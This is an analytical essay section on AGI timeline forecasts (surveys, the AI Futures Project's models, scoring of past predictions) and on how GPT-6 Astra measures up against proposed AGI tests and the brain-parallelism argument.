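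Even with the same definition, the forecast date can vary with how the question is asked. Some respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and others gave a probability for each of three years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects like this can shift the result by ten to fifteen years. The published date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they have to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if three researchers give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively, the median date is 2040 but the mean is 2057.

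The newest survey round dates from December 2024 and covers more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights their median estimate that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

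### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). The expert median of 2050 given in the first section comes from this panel. The superforecasters' median, under the same condition, was 2047.

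These dates are forecasts of when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The institute likes such questions because it can eventually score the answers, but they combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about colleagues' opinions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, found the same problem in an earlier question, in which panelists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios. The institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who answers 23% for rapid progress might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will agree it happened, or might be sure it will happen but expect only 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

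In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Another of the panel's questions used METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on eight-hour tasks by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts expected one doubling roughly every three years, whereas the recent pace had been one every four or five months. Either they expected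 progress to slow abruptly, or they had not worked out the doubling time that their two answers implied.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts from a mathematical model and revises them every few months. It dates three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
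- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the same idea for research. A company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.

The model projects the growth of effective computation and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder requires. The group first based this estimate on METR's task lengths. But nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the requirement.

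The method they trust most uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift of an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The ratio is 19, or 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

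All three numbers are uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year, to May 2029. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten delays it to early 2030.

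The other new method is based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this curve and guess how much a company would be earning once it had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project says these people may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Sarma and colleagues argue that models this influential need hostile testing by outsiders, as climate and economic models get.

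### Five forecasts in twenty months

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI; medians are later | Starting point |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Uplift and revenue |
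| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, caused a lasting misunderstanding of the group's forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, 2027 was only their most likely single year, and their medians were later. When the new model came out, news articles discussed how the group's dates had changed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied to what they considered common misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

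AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because new models had continued the fast trend and METR had improved its measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder must be able to do from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a matter of judgement, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by six months.

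The April forecast also depends on the trend speeding up. Going from the 1.5 hours of April 2026 to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that would take until autumn 2029, more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median.

The group has also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, they estimated 70% to 90%. They also recorded wrong predictions, including that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

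### The jump of November 2026

The largest change followed a report by METR on the pace of research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 2 to the power 0.8. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

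The forecasters then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
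| Keep only the runs of the main model that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |

Every author concluded that this milestone would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would exist before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. That condition may not hold, since in September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

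Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research has sped up but points out that this is little evidence about the step from automated AI research to expert work of every kind. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, since data from other fields may be slow to collect.

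He also thinks less of the acceleration is due to AI, because a company whose researchers become more productive should also give them more computing power for experiments. In one model he cites, twice the usual computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, which would account for about a third of a doubling in speed.

His other calculation depends on the difference between serial and parallel work. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even at a factor of 7, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. His figures fit a rule that making every researcher k times as fast is worth having k² times as many researchers, because extra people working in parallel get in one another's way. A factor of 7 is therefore worth 49 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of the headcount they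 would give up to keep AI, the median answer was about 40%, which by the same rule implies a factor of only 1.3.

This is a useful check on the high self-reports, but it probably overcorrects, because OpenAI's researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which already helped a good deal, rather than with no AI.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were reacting late, since the companies had already been describing their internal progress for months.

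### What company leaders and prediction platforms expect

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, though other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecast. Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, which he says must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

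Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher target is narrower than Amodei's prediction and closer to the AI Futures Project's second milestone than to AGI.

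All three companies need investors, staff and customers, who are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Their leaders also see unreleased models before outsiders do, so their forecasts contain real information. The leaders do not always take positions that obviously help their companies. Amodei now argues for slowing down, although a company near the front could benefit from a limit that also applies to its rivals.

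Metaculus forecasters have less at stake than company leaders. Their median forecasts were 2027 for the weak version of general AI and 2030 for the full version. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait on such questions has fallen from about 50 years to about five, even when the criteria include robotics.

### Why some people still expect decades

In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)'s 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not ask for a date, although the result is often quoted as evidence for long timelines. Someone could think that AGI needs a new idea and still expect that idea next year. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since long chains of reasoning trained by reinforcement learning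 were still new at the time.

A more specific reason is that AI learns inefficiently. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Developers need to do this training only once, since every copy of the model shares what it learned. The internet supplies enough text for it, but nobody has trillions of examples of how to run a hospital or rescue a failing business.

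In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument for longer timelines, that models do not learn on the job the way an employee does over months of correction. This is one of the best reasons to expect delay, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The most ambitious argument is a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. They imagine an engineer who can get as many examples as needed of how people act in different situations. The engineer must use these to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, but it only has to do so slightly more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to find such a program in a reasonable time would also solve a class of problems that most theorists think have no fast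 solution. If those theorists are right, the time needed would grow so quickly with the size of the situations that no realistic amount of computing would be enough.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers methods that must succeed on every possible pattern of behaviour, but human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. Learning systems also favour some patterns over others, which can make them good at the ones that occur in practice. Companies plan good delivery routes every day, even though finding the shortest route is hard in a similar formal sense.

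Language models are evidence for Guerzhoy's side. Writing is human behaviour, and models predict the next word far better than chance. The theorem would rule out this kind of modest success if human behaviour were a worst case. The proof also depends on the unproved assumption that the hard problems have no fast solution.

None of these arguments for long timelines involves parallelism. If the proof did apply to human behaviour, it would apply equally to a machine as parallel as the brain, because the search would still be astronomically long when divided among a trillion processors. Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreements among forecasters into three kinds: whether scaling and present designs are enough, how quickly AI will spread through society, and how quickly its abilities will grow once it helps to improve itself. Parallel hardware could matter to the first, but as one factor among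 many.

### Who was too slow, and by how much

Todd has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. In October 2026 he scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
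| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
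| Annual revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's forecasts were higher than most on the two benchmarks, but he still missed badly on both. His FrontierMath forecast was over three years too late, and he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Only the company leaders mostly expected progress too soon, and only slightly. According to Todd, things they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

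Nobody has tested whether that factor of one to three also holds for longer forecasts, but if it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12% in that time.

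Other assessments of forecasts reach different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 with the results and found the medians mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. Their only large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. If Epoch AI and Todd are using the same score, these forecasters did better at predicting the end of 2025 than Todd did in August 2025 at predicting the end of 2026.

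Leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. By August 2026, it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and only one, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Five predictions are too few to give a success rate, especially when they were chosen for their prominence. Todd's question of how late a forecast was is also more informative than a hit-or-miss grade, which treats a forecast that came true six months late the same as one that was wrong by decades.

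### Short-range scores and long-range disputes

Todd's results are good evidence that most people underestimated how fast AI would improve on things researchers can measure, but they are less direct evidence about AGI. Several of the forecasts missed for the same reason, the faster trend since 2024, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to six. The tests also have answers that a computer can check, and AI learns that kind of task most easily. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

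How much someone should change their forecast therefore depends on what they expected. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that AGI is decades away, and thinks benchmark progress this fast had a 20% chance of happening if they are right and a 60% chance if AGI is only years away. Their odds that AGI is decades away then fall from 4:1 to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. A person who always thought AI would master the tests and then stall on everything else has no reason to change their forecast, but they should be able to name something AI will fail to do.

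No forecast of AGI itself has been scored yet. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and fifteen years later that forecast is still open. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data.

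Surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. Some treat this agreement as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent, but survey respondents, Metaculus members and model builders all follow the same news. One impressive product can shift all their forecasts at once, as ChatGPT may have done in 2023.

Their review also proposes signs that should make people with long timelines reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research.

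## GPT-6 Astra measured against definitions of AGI

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI already existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to about this model, but left users to decide whether it qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes his own view: "I do think we're there". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

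The AGI Society pointed out the following week that neither man had specified a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman if he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In March, Huang had defined AGI as an AI that can create a company worth $1 billion. His September post did not mention that definition, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Nobody has built such a company with Astra.

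Both men have money at stake. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). These financial interests don't make the announcements false, but they are a reason to look at Astra's results instead.

### Astra and the proposed tests

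On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. The table covers the tests for which there is some evidence and two that need a robot.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse so well that a judge takes it for a person | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models only |
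| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which cover only part of most jobs |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | None completed, as far as Marcus knew at the launch |
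| Coffee test and Robot Student Test | Make coffee in a stranger's home; study as human students do | Astra has no body, so it cannot take them alone |

Astra clearly passes only ARC-AGI-3, and only in one of two set-ups. Passing some of the older tests would also be weak evidence of AGI. The Lovelace Test, for example, comes from a time when programmers understood their programs. A modern model may pass it too easily, because engineers can rarely explain in detail why a neural network produces a particular output.

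The employment results are harder to reconcile with AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation. Astra's scores of between 41% and 73% make it unlikely to meet that standard, although a benchmark score is not the share of an occupation's tasks that a model can do. OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work, but no benchmark weights tasks by their value.

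At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about ten tasks for AI. Roytburg lists three of them: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus as saying at the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The list is a strange measure of ordinary human ability because it mixes things almost everyone can do, such as following a comedy, with things almost no one can, such as writing an Oscar-winning film, so a system could fail several of the tasks and still be as general as most people.

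Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so its best performance is not in question. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts its breadth, and predicts in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

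Investors do not seem to expect an economic transformation soon. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that expectations of AGI should show up in real (after-inflation) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so growth of 10% would bring them near 10%. He told Roytburg that rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra added little. Rates reflect what investors believe about the economy, and investors could be wrong about the technology.

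### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan how to reach the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the benchmark defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses.

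ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because some people gave up or took more actions than the median. Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

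A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can keep notes for later in the game, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. A second harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to keep the reasoning and compress the record when it gets too long. The table shows the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons.

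| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after each move and has only a written record to go by. More reasoning helps considerably there, presumably because the model can reconstruct some of what it lost, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain. With the adapter, which lets the model keep its reasoning, the effort setting hardly matters. The adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on the games solved in both set-ups.

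So the 37-point gap between the best scores is mostly due to working memory. The model could learn the games, but it could not reliably remember what it had learned a few moves earlier. Memory alone was not enough, however, since OpenAI reports that the same two changes raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Arguably, the model should be allowed to keep its reasoning between moves, since the human testers kept theirs. Either way, the gap between the two set-ups cannot come from a shortage of parallel processing. The model had the same weights and design in both, and a larger data centre would not have restored the reasoning that the standard harness discarded.

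With its reasoning kept and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Its staff also noticed that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. But Huxiu points out that the model discards this notation afterwards and cannot build on it in later tasks. The adapter keeps a record for the model to reread but does not change the weights, so the benchmark tests memory within a game rather than learning over months.

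ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a definite goal and the same move always has the same effect, which is rarely true of jobs.

### A proof and other recent work

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, and according to OpenAI's proof, it need not. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a finite-time blowup for the forced problem, meaning that under a suitable outside force, a smooth solution to the equations breaks down after a limited time. The official problem allows such a force.

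The AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra found the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The discovery therefore cannot support a claim that Astra is AGI. Astra's contribution is still substantial. One of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks is to convert proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check, and this proof was a hard example, although the task requires converting arbitrary proofs. Which model did what matters little for the parallelism argument, because neither OpenAI nor its main rivals rely on brain-like hardware for their leading models.

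Genewein and colleagues mention other recent AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, checked them and drafted repairs. Axios lists tasks beyond programming that OpenAI says Astra can do, such as laying out a circuit board, animating a car's transmission and drafting a tax return. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show the range of work Astra can attempt but not how often it succeeds.

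Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. A mathematician who can solve FrontierMath's hardest problems can normally learn office work, but Astra scored 98% in mathematics and far lower on the work benchmarks in the table. One likely reason is that a computer can check a formal proof, so correct proofs are easy to reward in training, while much other work is harder to judge automatically.

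### Four abilities that are missing or disputed

**Learning after training.** Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so anything the model learns later has to fit into the text it is reading or into notes it can look up. One widely cited definition of AGI is matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. On its tests, GPT-5 scored 57% overall in 2025 and 0% for long-term memory. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that the zero was predictable because the memory test switches off external tools. The objection is fair for facts, which people also write down. It is weaker for skills, because rereading a file of instructions every morning would not make a new employee much more skilful.

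The main difficulty seems to be the learning method. When a network changes its weights to learn something new, it tends to lose some of what it knew, and learning something wrong can damage its other abilities. Nobody has traced these problems to a lack of brain-like parallelism.

The gap in learning from few examples has narrowed more than the others. In *The AI Race* (2024), Sublime argued that neural networks were a poor basis for AGI, partly because of how they had learned games. Sublime estimated that the Go program AlphaGo Zero played the equivalent of 44,750 years of human games. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, could not adapt to maps it had not trained on, though human players switch maps easily.

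Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are close to the opposite, since it worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people usually take. Sublime also said that AGI needs long-term memory so that it does not repeat its mistakes, and Astra still falls short of that requirement.

Training is still inefficient. It takes far more words than a child ever hears, and Astra had already been trained on all of them before it played its first game. Better learning methods might reduce the amount needed, and so might adding some feature of the brain that AI lacks. There is no evidence that this feature is parallelism, which networks already use heavily during training.

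**Physical work.** The scores the AGI Society lists for Astra do not cover physical skills. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* includes making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture among the things a median person can do. Existing measures for robots and self-driving cars, such as comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with human drivers', test other systems. Dettmers blames the slow progress of robots on the cost of collecting data about the physical world. The conjecture that physical skill needs the brain's dense three-dimensional wiring is the closest anyone has come to tracing one of these gaps to the brain's design.

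**Reliability over long tasks.** According to Huxiu, GPT-6 can work alone on 12-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, but only on 70-minute tasks at 80%. In May, METR measured over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at 80%, so Huxiu's and METR's figures may come from different tasks or methods.

The drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes is too steep to come only from small errors piling up. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour, and failed half of its 12-hour tasks, it would succeed on 80% of tasks of nearly four hours and about 93% of tasks of 70 minutes. The model also seems to lack the skills for certain kinds of task, even short ones, though more reliable steps would still help with long tasks.

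Other failures involve judgement. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. It fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in four months. Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. No one has attributed these failures to a lack of parallelism.

### The defender's best answer

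According to Huang's post, Astra was trained on chips in racks of 72, or about 1,400 racks, which any large company can buy. Astra can learn a new game with fewer actions than most people need. The strongest form of the parallelism argument implies that this should have required more brain-like hardware. However, Astra cannot do everything people can do, so it does not show that GPUs are enough for all human abilities.

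A defender of the parallelism argument can reply that the remaining gaps are where the brain's design matters. The brain stores what it learns in the same synapses it computes with, and constantly changes those synapses. A GPU has to fetch its weights from memory, and companies keep the cost down by applying each weight to many users' requests at once. That works only if the users share the same weights. If every copy of a model learned from its own experience, each would need its own set, and a GPU serving one copy would spend most of its time waiting for weights, as it does with a large recurrent network. A robot that learned from its own movements would have the same problem and would also have to react without delay.

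This argument is better than the original because it gives a mechanism and explains why learning on the job should be among the last abilities to arrive. The cost of such learning can also be estimated. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on nine H100s, which cost about $12 an hour at the lowest rental price of March 2026. Updating every weight by the usual training method takes roughly 16 times as much memory, or 134 GPUs at about $185 an hour. A private copy that worked for eight hours and then learned for one would cost around $36 per hour worked.

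That is far too much for a chatbot subscription but less than many professionals earn. The leading models are probably several times larger, which would raise the price, but developers can lower it by storing what each copy learns in a small set of extra weights and sharing the rest of the model between copies. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, counting improvements in both algorithms and chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cost would be offset in under two years. Memory bandwidth improves more slowly, so the hardware part of the saving could take longer.

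OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore afford private copies that learn from their work, at least for expensive jobs, but they don't know how to make the learning reliable. A defender who relies on this point is making the programming version of the argument, in which the brain learns in a way that nobody has yet discovered. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery to take decades or to require a different kind of chip.

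The parallelism argument is stronger for robots, because a machine that has to carry its own computer cannot use 134 GPUs, while the brain needs only 20 watts. But a robot can send its data to a computer elsewhere for anything that does not need an instant reaction. The best evidence for the argument would be a neuromorphic machine that learns from experience, or handles objects, better than a GPU system given the same data. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey are large enough for researchers to begin such comparisons, but neither has yet produced such a result.
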